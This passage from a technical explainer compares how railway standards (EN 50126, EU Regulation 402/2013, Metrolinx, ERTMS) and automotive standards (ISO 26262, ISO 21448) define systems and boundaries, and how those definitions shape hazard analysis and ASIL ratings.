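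The specification is mandatory for projects that make technical or operational changes to the railway or alter how staff maintain it. Routine maintenance is exempt, including replacing a component with an identical one. Someone competent in safety management must draft the definition, with support from people who know the affected technology.

Metrolinx asks for several kinds of boundary and interface, including physical and geographical limits, power and signalling connections, and contacts with other projects, suppliers, neighbours and road users. It also lists interfaces with human activities, such as repairs, emergency procedures and staff training. An engineer who includes no human activities must give the reasons, and the specification repeats this requirement in its section on operations. The repetition is probably deliberate. Designers can easily overlook the people who use their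 equipment, and having to write down reasons at least makes them decide consciously whether to leave those people out.

The rules for assumptions are also stricter than in the European list. Engineers must state how they plan to validate each assumption. If they assume that a subsystem will differ from an existing reference version, they must identify and justify the difference. For the driver's camera screens, they would need a plan to validate the assumption about platform lighting, perhaps by surveying every station at night.

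Metrolinx has the definition updated continuously and schedules new versions in phase 5, when engineers add the system's architecture, and phase 10, when the railway accepts the system. A project also needs the definition to pass formal reviews, including the one that permits operation. This gives the contractor a practical reason to keep the document current, even when the project is running late.

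The contractor writes a preliminary version of the system definition even earlier, in phase 1, as part of its bid. This timing is awkward because the contractor has an interest in a narrow scope. Metrolinx and the project's independent safety assessor review the preliminary version, which should reduce the problem. Several of the headings correspond to the European criteria for a significant change, including novelty, complexity, monitoring and reversibility.

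Metrolinx also judges the finished definition by whether an independent safety assessor who reads it would gain a good understanding of how the changed system will perform its functions. This is a reasonable test of clarity but a weaker test of completeness, because a clear definition can still leave out people such as night cleaners.

### A train control system, defined before its hazards

The EEIG ERTMS Users Group's *Justification Report for the Safety Requirements and Requirements to Safety Analysis* (2005, document 04E084) applies the method to a much larger system, the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which lets trains cross borders without changing their signalling equipment. Its main component, the European Train Control System (ETCS), tells drivers how fast and how far they may go and can apply the brakes if they exceed these limits. The European Union Agency for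 Railways hosts the report.

The group wanted one set of safety requirements for all countries. National railways had been doing their own hazard analyses, and the results differed enough to threaten the goal of running trains across borders. The group concluded that the analyses needed a common basis, above all a common system definition and boundary. It followed EN 50126 and EN 50129, a related signalling standard, and described the system's structure, interfaces, boundary and functions before identifying any hazards.

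To define the structure, the engineers began with the European technical specifications for control and signalling. They listed the elements on the train, such as the ETCS computer and the equipment that measures speed and distance, and those beside the track, such as the radio block centre, which sends trains permission to proceed. They then listed the interfaces and found that the specifications omitted several that a safety analysis needs, including those with the driver, the data about each train, maintenance, and the operator of the radio block centre.

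The finished model has eleven inputs and four outputs. The system can affect the outside world only through the outputs, which go to the emergency brake, the driver, and national signalling equipment on the train and beside the track.

The group puts some of the driver's tasks inside the system boundary and others outside it. Entering train data and acknowledging ETCS messages are inside, because the driver is operating the system. Using the ordinary driving controls and watching the track for obstacles are outside, because the driver is driving the train. The group divides the signaller's work in a similar way. Dividing the tasks is more precise than putting the whole person on one side, because it separates mistakes in using ETCS, such as typing the wrong train length, from other driving mistakes, such as missing a fallen tree.

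Political decisions set part of the boundary. A political process had already fixed the scope of the technical specifications, and a separate decision excluded the most advanced level of ERTMS. *Interlockings*, which stop signallers from setting conflicting routes, were outside the boundary because they remained national equipment. The group acknowledges that its scope therefore cannot guarantee overall safety.

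It also assumes that the other systems influencing ETCS are "ideal" and function without errors. Real interlockings are not error-free, but the assumption lets the engineers concentrate on what ETCS itself might do wrong. The group states that an assessment of the whole railway would have to drop this assumption.

To define the functions, the engineers divided a train's movement into seven stages, from planning to conclusion, and listed what has to happen in each. Experts then marked which functions were relevant to the control and signalling system. Observing the speed limit on a bridge is relevant, for example, but keeping the doors closed while the train moves is not. The engineers combined the relevant functions with a checklist of ways a function can fail, such as "too early/too late", and used expert judgement to produce a log of hazards.

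Finally, they compared every hazard with the boundary. For example, ETCS uses a train's braking power to calculate when the train must start to slow down. If the train's paperwork overstates its braking power, the group classifies this as an error from outside the system and doesn't analyse it further. If somebody enters too high a figure into ETCS, the error is a possible cause of a hazard inside the system, and the supplier has to analyse it. In both cases, ETCS may calculate the wrong braking curve and the train may stop too late.

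The group paid most attention to hazards that appear at one of the four outputs, which it called system hazards. One example is a train that starts to roll backwards without permission when ETCS fails to apply the emergency brake. These hazards were to have a maximum tolerable rate, but the group had not agreed on common rates by 2005, so it included examples from individual countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom. It had more success with the system definition and the list of hazards, which are perhaps easier to agree on than how much risk to accept.

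### IEC 62278-1 and the new annex

IEC published IEC 62278-1 on 24 July 2025. Together with its second part, it replaces a standard from 2002. The new text adds a clause on systems with several levels and another on safety cases. It also adds Annex D, which gives guidance on what to include in a system definition and how to develop it through repeated revisions, list functions and break them into smaller ones, and identify the parties and boundaries involved.

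Annex D is informative, meaning it contains advice but no requirements. CENELEC's 2015 draft of Part 1 already had an annex with almost the same headings, so Annex D is less new than IEC's list of changes suggests. Engineers outside Europe are likely to benefit most from the annex. The European text has also continued to develop, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue lists an amendment to Part 2 dated 16 December 2024.

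On existing railways, IEC 62278-1 applies only to the aspects being modified, as far as reasonably practicable. The European regulation similarly focuses on changes. This is practical for railways because their tunnels and embankments may be more than a century old, whereas a car maker can define most of a new vehicle before the first one leaves the factory.

### Rail and automotive definitions compared

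| | ISO 26262 | EN 50126 and IEC 62278-1 | Regulation 402/2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of analysis | A function, or part of one, at the level of the whole vehicle | Any level, from a complete railway to a component | Any part of the railway that somebody changes |
| People and procedures | Usually outside the item; engineers describe its interaction with the driver | Can be inside, because people can perform a system's functions | Inside where relevant, although a "technical system" excludes its operators |
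| Assumptions | Engineers state what the item needs from other items and its operating environment | Engineers state assumptions and, in CENELEC's draft guidance, check and update them throughout the life cycle | The proposer states those that limit the risk assessment and documents them for an independent assessor |
| Legal force | Not itself law in the United States or the European Union, but influential in German liability cases | Standards without an approval process; a customer such as Metrolinx can require their use | Binding in all EU member states; the full process applies to significant changes |

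## How the definition determines which hazards are found

In a HARA under ISO 26262, engineers systematically combine the functions and situations in the item definition and ask whether each combination could hurt somebody. If the definition omits a function or situation, they don't consider any of the combinations that include it.

### Combining functions, guide words and situations

The usual technique for finding hazards is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers at the chemical company ICI developed in the early 1970s to find out how a plant could depart from its design. A team combines a part, such as a valve, and a parameter, such as flow, with a *guide word* such as "too much". Car engineers can instead apply guide words to the functions in an item definition.

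With five guide words, the three functions of the invented parking brake give 15 malfunctions.

| Guide word | F1: apply on request | F2: release on request | F3: release on driving off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The wheels stay free | The wheels stay clamped | The wheels stay clamped |
| Too much | The motors clamp hard enough to damage the brake | The motors back off too far, so the next application takes longer | As for F2 |
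| Too late | The wheels lock after several seconds | The wheels come free after several seconds | The wheels come free when the engine is already pulling far too hard |
| Unrequested | The wheels lock although nobody pulled the switch | The wheels come free although nobody pushed the switch | The wheels come free although the driver is not driving off |
| Stuck | The motors stop halfway and the brake grips weakly | The motors stop halfway and the brake drags | As for F2 |

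The team then puts each malfunction into each operational situation. The definition lists four, including parking on a steep street and starting uphill in a queue. It also allows public roads and temperatures down to −40 °C, so the team might add four more: parking on level ground, driving through town, driving on a motorway and taking an icy bend. The number of candidate hazardous events is then:

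3 functions × 5 guide words × 8 situations = 120

Most of these candidates would cause no harm. If the brake clamps without a request in a parked car, nothing happens, but on an icy bend the same malfunction could lock the rear wheels and spin the car. *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems* (Beckers, Holling and colleagues, 2016) requires engineers who set a fault or situation aside to give a reason or name another one that covers it. They also have to use every relevant fault and situation in at least one hazard. This check finds candidates the team lost between steps, but not functions that nobody listed.

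If the team forgets F3, for example, 40 of the 120 candidates disappear. The other 80 still look complete, because each remaining function has its five guide words and eight situations. Some of the loss doesn't matter, because a brake that releases by itself on a steep street is the same event under F2 as under F3. But only F3 leads directly to the case where the automatic release comes too late in an uphill queue. The driver presses the accelerator harder, the brake suddenly releases, and the car jumps into the one in front.

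The choice of guide words also limits which hazards the team finds. The list above lacks "too early", which would prompt the team to consider F3 freeing the wheels before the engine can hold the car on the hill. An experienced analyst might find this under "unrequested", but a less experienced one might miss it. Beckers and colleagues used "no", "unintended", "early" and "late", half the guide words in the HAZOP standard, because they had little time.

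Real parking brakes do more than the invented one. *Parking brake* (Batagini, Moro Junior and Oliveira, 2025) describes brakes that engage when the driver switches off the ignition and respond to locking requests from other systems. If the driver holds the button while the car is moving, the brake also sends the stability control software a request to slow the car. Adding these three functions would double the candidates to 240. One would be a request to brake at motorway speed that the driver never made, which few people would associate with a parking brake. The invented definition leaves braking while moving to the foot brake system, so the parking brake team would probably not consider this candidate.

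### From one candidate to a safety goal

If F2, "unrequested", occurs on a steep street after the driver has parked and walked away, the brake frees the wheels. On a 20% slope, gravity accelerates the car at about 1.9 m/s², ignoring friction. The car rolls almost a metre in the first second and could reach about 30 km/h in five seconds.

The team rates this event for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). According to ISO's guideline to the standard, a hazard in a car does not always lead to an accident. The outcome also depends on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard in the situation where it occurs, and whether they can do something about it. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the classes from the 2011 edition.

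| Class | Severity | Exposure: how often the situation arises | Controllability: who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers or other road users |
| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% |
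| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the brake fails. ISO gives the resulting ASIL in a table with 36 cells, but simple addition produces the same answers when no class is zero:

- S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D
- S + E + C = 9 gives ASIL C
- S + E + C = 8 gives ASIL B
- S + E + C = 7 gives ASIL A
- a lower total gives QM, for "quality management"

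QM means that the car maker's normal quality measures are sufficient. A class of zero also leads to QM.

A car rolling down a street can kill a pedestrian, so the team chooses S3. If the team has in mind hilly towns, where drivers park on slopes almost every day, it chooses E4. Nobody is in the car to stop it, and somebody walking behind it may not notice in time, so the team chooses C3. The total is 10, so the event gets ASIL D.

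The team then writes a *safety goal*, a top-level requirement for preventing or limiting the event. Here it might be "The parking brake must not free the wheels of a parked car unless the driver releases it or drives off." Beckers and colleagues give each goal a safe state, in this case clamped wheels, and a fault tolerance time, which is how long the fault can last before it becomes dangerous. One goal can cover several events, and an event with a QM rating needs no goal.

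ASIL D makes the later work much stricter. ISO 26262 requires a functional safety assessment for items with a safety goal at ASIL C or D, which engineers can omit or simplify at ASIL B. It also highly recommends that testers deliberately insert faults into software units (fault injection) at ASIL D, but only recommends this at the lower levels.

### Narrowing the environment

The team can lower this rating without changing the brake. Suppose the manufacturer puts it in a small delivery van and states in the definition that the van works on flat sites and parks on a steep street only a few times a year. The severity and controllability stay the same, but the exposure falls from E4 to E2:

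- original environment: 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, ASIL D
- flat sites: 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, ASIL B

If the definition ruled out slopes, the exposure would be E0 and the team would not need the safety goal. This is reasonable if the vans stay on flat ground, but if a customer buys some for a hilly town, the rating is wrong even though it follows correctly from the definition.

Describing a situation in too much detail can have a similar effect. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* warns that very detailed scenes are less probable, so they get lower exposure classes and lower ASILs. A car may park on a steep street every day, but rarely on a steep, icy street at night with a child behind it. At E1, the total for that scene is 7, which gives ASIL A. A team that divided steep streets into enough such scenes could make each one look rare.

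Khastgir and colleagues note that higher ASILs add considerably to development costs, so car makers are always under pressure to lower the ratings. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, point out that ISO 26262 neither states what level of risk is acceptable nor quantifies how much risk the measures for each ASIL must remove. A reviewer who suspects that ASIL B is too low for the van therefore has no published figure to check it against, and has to challenge the description of where the van will operate.

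### What the team may take credit for

Where the item's boundary is drawn can also change a rating, because ISO 26262 treats protection inside the item differently from protection outside it. The 2011 edition states that safety mechanisms planned for the item, or already present in its predecessors, "shall not be considered" in the hazard analysis and risk assessment.

Without this rule, the reasoning would be circular. For example, the brake's software might ignore a release command when the driver's seat is empty. If the team assumed that this check worked, it would consider a runaway car unlikely and give it a low rating. The engineers could then develop the check to a low standard, even though the low rating depended on it. Under the rule, the team rates the event as if the check did not exist, and the check must then meet the requirements of ASIL D.

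*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* explains that teams using the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 assume that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly. They can therefore count on an independent measure outside the item to make an event less serious or less common.

The invented definition, for example, puts the automatic gearbox outside the boundary. When the driver selects Park, a metal pawl locks the gearbox. If the pawl is independent of the brake, an unrequested brake release makes the car roll only when the driver has forgotten to select Park. If the driver forgets a few times a year, the exposure is E2 and the event gets ASIL B.

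Now suppose the engineers define the item as everything that holds a parked car still, including the pawl. The hazardous event becomes a parked car rolling away. The engineers can no longer count on the pawl to lower the rating, because it is one of the item's own protections. The rating therefore returns to D, even though the car's parts are the same.

The difference may be smaller in the finished car than in the analysis. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a requirement with a high ASIL between redundant elements (ASIL decomposition) if they show that the elements are sufficiently independent. So wherever they draw the boundary, the engineers have to examine whether one fault could disable both the brake and the pawl. But if the pawl is outside the item, the brake's ASIL B depends on a part that another team controls. The rating would no longer hold if the manufacturer put the same brake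 into an electric car without a pawl.

### A slow vehicle with 21,312 candidates

Companies seldom publish a HARA, so most examples are invented or incomplete. The German project on the unmanned roadworks vehicle is an exception, with two published analyses. The vehicle drives itself along the hard shoulder behind a maintenance crew's vehicle at about 10 km/h. It stays about 90 metres behind the crew in "follow mode" and closes to about 10 metres in "coupled mode" to pass the lanes where cars join or leave the motorway. It also has a "safe halt" mode and a manual mode, in which a person drives it to the site.

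For the first analysis, *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events* derives 16 functions from the item definition. It uses guide words to find 37 malfunctions, then combines these with about 145 scenes in each of the four modes. It keeps the scenes coarse, classing weather and road width only as "valid" or "invalid", partly to avoid artificially low exposure ratings.

| Mode | Combinations generated | Left after automatic filtering | Hazardous, according to experts |
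|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |
| Total | 21,312 | 1,462 | 750 |

*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification* later gives 750 as the number left after automatic filtering, but in the original table 750 is the number the experts judged hazardous.

The filter removed combinations that made no sense, such as failing to see an obstacle on an empty hard shoulder, and those with more than one fault at a time. The speed limit in the definition had a particularly large effect. In each of the three automated modes, half of the combinations involved driving at 80 km/h, and the filter rejected them all because the vehicle may drive itself at only 10 km/h. Rejecting them is a sensible way to save work if the vehicle reliably obeys the limit, so the team still needs to consider what happens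 if it doesn't.

In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) took a different approach to the second analysis. In a series of meetings, experts from the project's companies and universities went through the functions and agreed on malfunctions, hazards, scenarios, ratings and goals. Their final table has 59 rows: four at ASIL D, one at C, 21 at B, two at A and 31 at QM. From these they derived 17 safety goals.

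Several of these results follow directly from the item definition. The most surprising is probably the rating for obstacle detection. The experts assign only QM to a failure to stop for a person standing between the vehicle and a broken-down car. At such a low speed they expect severe but not fatal injuries (S2), such obstacles are rare (E2), and the person can easily step aside (C1), for a total of 5. A vehicle that did the same job at motorway speed might be rated S3 and C3, which would bring the total to 8, or ASIL B, even with the same exposure.

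The maximum steering angle in the definition also affects the analysis. The first versions had a single goal of keeping the vehicle on the hard shoulder, with high ratings for everything involved. The experts then separated steering errors within the defined limits from errors beyond them. An error within the limits makes the vehicle drift slowly into the next lane, and other drivers can usually react, so the goal of staying on the hard shoulder drops to ASIL B. A larger error could make the vehicle swerve across the whole motorway, so the goal of preventing excessive steering gets ASIL D. The component that enforces the steering limit takes on the strict requirements, so this split does not evade the rule on safety mechanisms.

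Some hazards disappeared when the project narrowed its plans. The vehicle was originally supposed to move into the right-hand lane to get around obstacles. The project dropped this function because it was too difficult with the available resources, so the experts no longer had to analyse a slow, driverless vehicle deliberately entering fast traffic. The restriction removes that danger but leaves the vehicle stuck behind a broken-down car until somebody helps.

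Another restriction appears only in the operating instructions, which forbid anyone to start automated driving without a leading vehicle. Because of this rule, the experts choose E0 for two rows in which the vehicle follows the hard shoulder without a crew vehicle in front and eventually enters traffic. Given their severity and controllability classes, both rows would remain at QM even if workers broke the rule a few times a year. They would reach ASIL A only if workers broke it about once a month.

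Interfaces, by contrast, added hazards to the analysis. The experts wanted to analyse only the parts specific to automated driving, so they defined the item as the control logic and excluded the steering and brakes. But the logic can send commands to both, even while a person is driving the vehicle to work. The experts therefore also had to consider manual mode, which accounts for two of the four rows at ASIL D, unintended steering and braking that locks the wheels. If they had left these connections out of the definition, they might have missed some of the most dangerous events.

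Stolte and colleagues found it hard to keep the definition and the HARA consistent, even for such a limited vehicle. The definition was mostly ordinary text, and the experts extracted the functions by hand. This took several attempts because they overlooked some functions and described others in contradictory ways. Stolte and colleagues warn that relying on expert knowledge alone could lead a team to miss scenarios. The more systematic analysis reduces but does not eliminate this risk, since its researchers know of no way to measure completeness.

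### Starting from the vehicle's behaviour

This kind of analysis is much harder for a self-driving car in a city. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues argue that the HARA in the 2018 edition does not directly suit automated driving, partly because the number of relevant situations may be vast. There are also more malfunctions to consider. If a driverless car crosses into the oncoming lane, the cause might be poor lane detection, a bad map position, a planning error or a broken steering motor. If the analysis combines each of these with the same road, it records the same crash several times.

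*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification* offers a simpler method, developed for a project in which eight German universities were building four driverless city cars. Analysts describe what the car should do in a scenario, then consider six ways its movement could deviate from that. The car could fail to speed up, slow down or change direction when it should, or it could do any of these when it shouldn't. Analysts combine each scene with these six deviations instead of with every malfunction, which leaves fewer combinations to examine. All 37 malfunctions of the roadworks vehicle fit into the six deviations. For that vehicle's 108 relevant scenes, the method would reduce the combinations in each mode from 3,996 (37 × 108) to 648 (6 × 108).

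In the worked example, a pedestrian steps out from a hidden spot at the side of a two-lane street and stops at the centre line. The car should slow down, move to the far side of its lane and pass carefully. By introducing deviations, the researchers found three hazardous scenarios for the pedestrian: the car doesn't slow down, it accelerates, or it turns towards the pedestrian. They found two for the passengers, who could be hurt if the car brakes sharply or swerves into something at the roadside.

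The method makes the analysis less dependent on a complete list of functions. For the parking brake, analysts might consider a car that moves when it should stand still, even if nobody had remembered to list the automatic release. They still need the right scenarios and a correct description of what the car should do in each. They could also miss hazards unrelated to the car's movement, such as a door closing on a passenger's hand.

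The researchers acknowledge two other drawbacks. First, engineers have to work out afterwards which functions could cause each hazard, whereas the conventional method provides these links from the start. Second, although the shorter list makes an early analysis more manageable, systematic methods can still generate more scenarios than people can examine by hand, even for a single type of road. The published example has no ASIL ratings, so it doesn't show whether the two methods would lead to equally strict safety goals.

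### Agreement between teams

If the definition largely determines which hazards are found, teams that share a definition should reach similar results. Two small studies test parts of this idea, but neither compared teams given different definitions of the same system, so the evidence about the definition's influence is indirect.

Beckers and colleagues gave eight master's students who all worked in the car industry the same definition of an electronic steering column lock, which stops thieves from steering a car. They also received four guide words and a list of driving situations. Working alone for 90 minutes, the students correctly completed 73% of the fields for faults, 72% for situations, 84% for hazards, 84% for ratings and 69% for safety goals. After they formed two teams to agree on the most serious hazard, the scores rose to 94% for hazards and 88% for ratings.

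The study suggests that fairly inexperienced engineers can find most of the expected hazards if they have a clear definition and a method. However, the researchers compared the answers mainly with a solution that they and other experts had already prepared for the same lock, so overlooking a hazard that was missing from both the definition and that solution would not have lowered anyone's score. The team results also came from two groups whose members had just done the exercise individually, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

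Khastgir and colleagues found much less agreement, but their participants were given the hazardous events and only had to rate them. The researchers divided 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessments into three groups and asked them to rate two events for a small driverless pod. In one, the pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes unexpectedly. In the first round, the groups' ratings for the collision ranged from ASIL A to C. After the researchers mixed the groups, two chose C and the third chose QM, a gap of three levels.

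The researchers then handed out rules for choosing severity and controllability, such as a table of speeds and types of obstacle. In the next round, all three groups still gave different ratings for both events. In the last round, they agreed on ASIL A for the unexpected braking, although they disagreed about its severity, and their ratings for the collision still differed. With only three groups, and no separate groups working without the rules, it is hard to know whether the rules helped.

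The disagreement about exposure is the most relevant to the item definition. The researchers had not written any rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, yet the groups' exposure ratings for the collision varied more than their ratings for severity or controllability. The description of the pod listed its level of automation, its communication with roadside equipment, its emergency stop button, its lack of a steering wheel and pedals, and its top speed of 25 km/h, but not where it would operate. The groups made their own assumptions about the system, and one asked for more information about the pod's intended environment.

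## Hazards the definition leaves out, and rules that bring them back

A missing description of the operating environment, as with the driverless pod, is easier to notice than a hazard that an analysis excludes from the start. A hazard can be excluded because it falls outside the standard's scope or its definition of a hazard, because it lies outside the boundary or between two teams' boundaries, or because somebody has assumed that it will not occur. Several rules in European rail law bring some of these hazards back into the analysis.

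### Outside the standard's scope

Part 3 of ISO 26262 excludes electric shock, fire, smoke, heat, radiation, toxicity and similar hazards, unless malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related electronics directly causes them. A battery fire in an electric car is in scope if faulty charging software overcharged the battery, but not if a piece of metal on the road pierced it. The standard also excludes one-off electronic systems in special vehicles, such as systems for drivers with disabilities.

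These omissions are the easiest to deal with because the standard states them on its first page. ISO notes that other standards for particular applications can complement this one. But somebody still has to check that another standard covers the pierced battery and that a team is applying it.

### Two meanings of "hazard"

ISO 26262 defines hazards in terms of malfunctioning behaviour, but EN 50126 does not. *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces a note to the ISO definition that limits it to the ISO 26262 series and gives the general meaning as a potential source of harm. The European Commission's Regulation 402/2013 uses the railway wording, "a condition that could lead to an accident", which can apply even where no equipment is involved.

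A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians can fail to brake even when its camera and computer work as designed. Philip Koopman and William Widen explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that if the images used to train pedestrian-detection software include too few people in yellow clothing, the software may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. If it doesn't, the car will not brake when the worker steps into the road, even though the camera takes a sharp picture and the computer runs the software without error.

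If a driverless train had the same camera, its inability to recognise the worker would clearly be a hazard under the railway definition. Under ISO 26262, whether it is a hazard depends on how the engineers worded the item definition. If they wrote that the car brakes for any pedestrian in its path, they could argue that the failure to brake was unintended and therefore a malfunction. If they wrote that it brakes for any pedestrian the camera recognises, the car did what they specified. The second wording describes the camera's abilities more realistically, but it removes the hazard from the analysis.

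The broader definition covers any condition that could lead to an accident, including darkness, rain and a tired signaller, and no team can study every such condition in depth. The Commission therefore limits the search to "reasonably foreseeable" hazards and allows experts to set aside those whose risk is so small that further safety measures would be unreasonable. The experts must still record these hazards and justify the decision so that an independent assessor can check it. They must also consider whether all the small risks together stay below a defined share of the total risk. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to quantify a system's total risk, and car companies usually judge each hazard separately and consider the vehicle safe if no single risk is unreasonable.

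### Is a system safe if it does what its designers intended?

Koopman and Widen's main criticism of ISO 26262 is that it implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. One of their examples is a US recall of cars whose maker had programmed the driving automation system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The cars did what their designers intended, but that behavior broke traffic law.

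ISO doesn't dispute this description. It had published a partial answer, ISO 21448, two years before Koopman and Widen wrote. In that standard's introduction, ISO (2022) states that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". This was reasonable for the products that ISO 26262 was designed for, such as airbags, which don't have to work out whether a shape is a person. Schildbach considers the safety of the intended behaviour trivial or of minor relevance for airbags and stability control, but a major challenge for automated vehicles.

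ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It adapts the ISO 26262 definition of a hazard, replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level". Under this definition, a hazard does not require a departure from the design intent.

The standard attributes such hazards to *functional insufficiencies*, which are either gaps in the specification or limits of the technology. An insufficiency can remain unnoticed until a *triggering condition* activates it. In the yellow jacket example, the insufficiency is the software's poor recognition of people in yellow, and the triggering condition is a worker in yellow standing in the car's path. Engineers might train the software on more suitable images, add a radar, or prevent the function from operating near roadworks. They then test the car in known hazardous scenarios, estimate the risk from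 unknown ones, and keep looking for problems after the car goes on sale.

ISO also provides an overview of which standards cover which causes. It would divide the same missed pedestrian as follows:

| Why the car did not brake | Where ISO places the cause |
|---|---|
| A wire to the camera broke | ISO 26262 |
| The software could not recognise a person in yellow | ISO 21448 |
| A confusing display made the driver think automatic braking was on | ISO 21448 and European principles for in-vehicle displays and controls |
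| The driver fell asleep while supervising an automated system | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, as foreseeable misuse |
| An attacker disabled the camera through a security flaw | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |

The division gives each cause to people with suitable methods, but nobody knows all the causes at the start of a project, so the teams have to compare their lists. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be seen as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 covers, but it keeps the two separate because they require different measures.

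ISO 21448 has its own exclusions, including cybersecurity threats, direct harm from the technology (such as eye damage from a laser sensor), and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. It does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver activating a motorway function in a city.

Koopman and Widen think ISO 21448 is only a partial solution. They object that it assumes engineers can write a complete enough specification, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level, before the vehicle's first release. This may be impossible if the hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning that there are a great many of them and each is very rare.

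As an invented example, suppose a car could encounter 10,000 different hazards, each about once in 100 million km. Together they would occur about once every 10,000 km. Test drives totalling 10 million km would reveal about 950 of them. If the company fixed all 950, the remaining hazards would still occur about once every 11,000 km. This example is pessimistic because it assumes that each repair fixes only one hazard, whereas better training images might improve recognition of people in many kinds of unusual clothing at once. But test drives alone would not show whether a repair had also fixed hazards that the cars never encountered.

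An analysis that mainly considers collisions could also overlook the risk of delaying emergency services. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Some robotaxis stop when they cannot handle a situation, which may be safest for the car and its passengers but can leave a fire engine stuck behind it. Although nobody definitively showed that these incidents had harmed anyone, as Koopman and Widen note, the delays still created a risk.

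They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which would usually be a sufficiently low risk. Another might require a robotaxi to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby. They prefer such rules because they don't think a vehicle company has the resources to analyse every hazard in a city's traffic. This is sensible, but somebody still has to choose the constraints, and they can overlook one just as they can overlook a hazard.

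The existing standards' phrase "hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level" could already be read to include blocking a fire engine, but Koopman and Widen expect companies that mainly want to comply with a standard to choose the interpretation that costs them least. The two possible descriptions of the pedestrian camera suggest that they are right to worry. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision since 14 October 2025, so that standard may change.

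### Between the modules of a driverless train

A broad definition of a hazard does not guarantee a broad analysis. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), from a European research project on automated trains, covers automatic train operation (ATO) without a driver, either with an attendant on board or with no operating staff at all. It uses the regulation's definition but analyses only hazards that arise when a function fails.

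The team examined three modules. The driving module controls acceleration and braking and stops the train at platforms. The processing module responds to incidents, such as a fire alarm, in place of the driver and attendant. The repository exchanges information about the train and its route with trackside equipment. Other teams were responsible for remote driving and for perception, which detects what is around the train. Another team was expected to analyse the whole system's operation from the top down.

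Within these limits, the work is systematic. The researchers considered five ways each output of each function could go wrong, much as in a HAZOP, and traced the effects from the function to the module, and then to the train and the railway. One entry covers a driving module that requests too much acceleration.

This method would probably not find a hazard that arises when both modules do what their designers specified. For example, the perception module might report a possible person on the track with 60% certainty, while the processing module applies the brakes only at 80%. The train would then hit the person even though the perception module's estimate was correct and the processing module followed its rule. Foreste and colleagues recognise the general problem, writing that perception and processing "cannot be easily functionally split" from a safety perspective and that the teams need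 to cross-check their results.

It isn't clear who is responsible for such a hazard. The researchers assume that the top-down analysis will find hazards not caused by the failure of any single function. Combining the four analyses was outside their task, and they did not know whether anyone had planned to do it. Their final revision, in December 2025, proposes a consolidated hazard log for a later phase, following suggestions from the European Union Agency for Railways. The log would be a sensible place to record the mismatch between 60% and 80%, but the proposal does not name anyone to prepare it.

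An earlier project shows why ownership matters. Its safety experts identified hazards in version 0.3.0 of the specification and gave the designers the list with little further discussion. The designers resolved only some of the hazards, so known ones were still present in version 1.0.0.

The specification also limited which hazards the team could identify. It described the functions for coupling and separating trains, but not the operational process that these functions would support. The researchers concluded that nobody could identify the hazards properly until that process was described. The same applied to emergency procedures, including evacuation.

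Foreste and colleagues state openly what they excluded and which team they expect to cover it, and the analysis of three modules alone fills 87 pages, so it would be unfair to call this division of work careless. CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017) gives guidance on identifying a system's interfaces for the risk analysis. The train project shows that engineers can describe an interface well and still not know who will analyse the hazards there.

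### Hazards that assumptions remove

Foreste and colleagues list assumptions as well as exclusions. For example, they assume that driverless trains operate only when the train control system ETCS is in one of two supervised modes, and that the horn is tested every day. They also assume that safety measures outside the three modules are fully independent of those modules.

They rely on ETCS to control speeding completely, provided its data is correct. The ERTMS Users Group had already placed errors in a train's paperwork, such as overstated braking power, outside the boundary of its ETCS analysis. A wrong figure in the paperwork could therefore fall outside both analyses, because the Users Group excluded such errors and the other analysis assumes the data is correct.

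The analysis can expose a bad assumption about a function if that function is inside the boundary. The designers had assumed that every function of the driving module needed only "basic integrity", the lowest safety level. The researchers could not confirm this. For the function that starts opening the doors, they calculated a maximum tolerable failure rate of one per billion hours, which corresponds to SIL 4, the highest level. They recommended changing the design or adding independent protection.

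Assumptions that have been true for a long time are harder to notice. Under existing European guidance, a passenger alarm alerts the driver in the cab, and the train brakes if the driver does not respond within 10 seconds. On a driverless train, the alarm might go to a control centre instead, but the train may not have a connection everywhere on the line. If it brakes automatically when nobody responds, it could stop in a tunnel with a fire on board. The rule makes sense only if somebody in the cab can override the brake and drive on.

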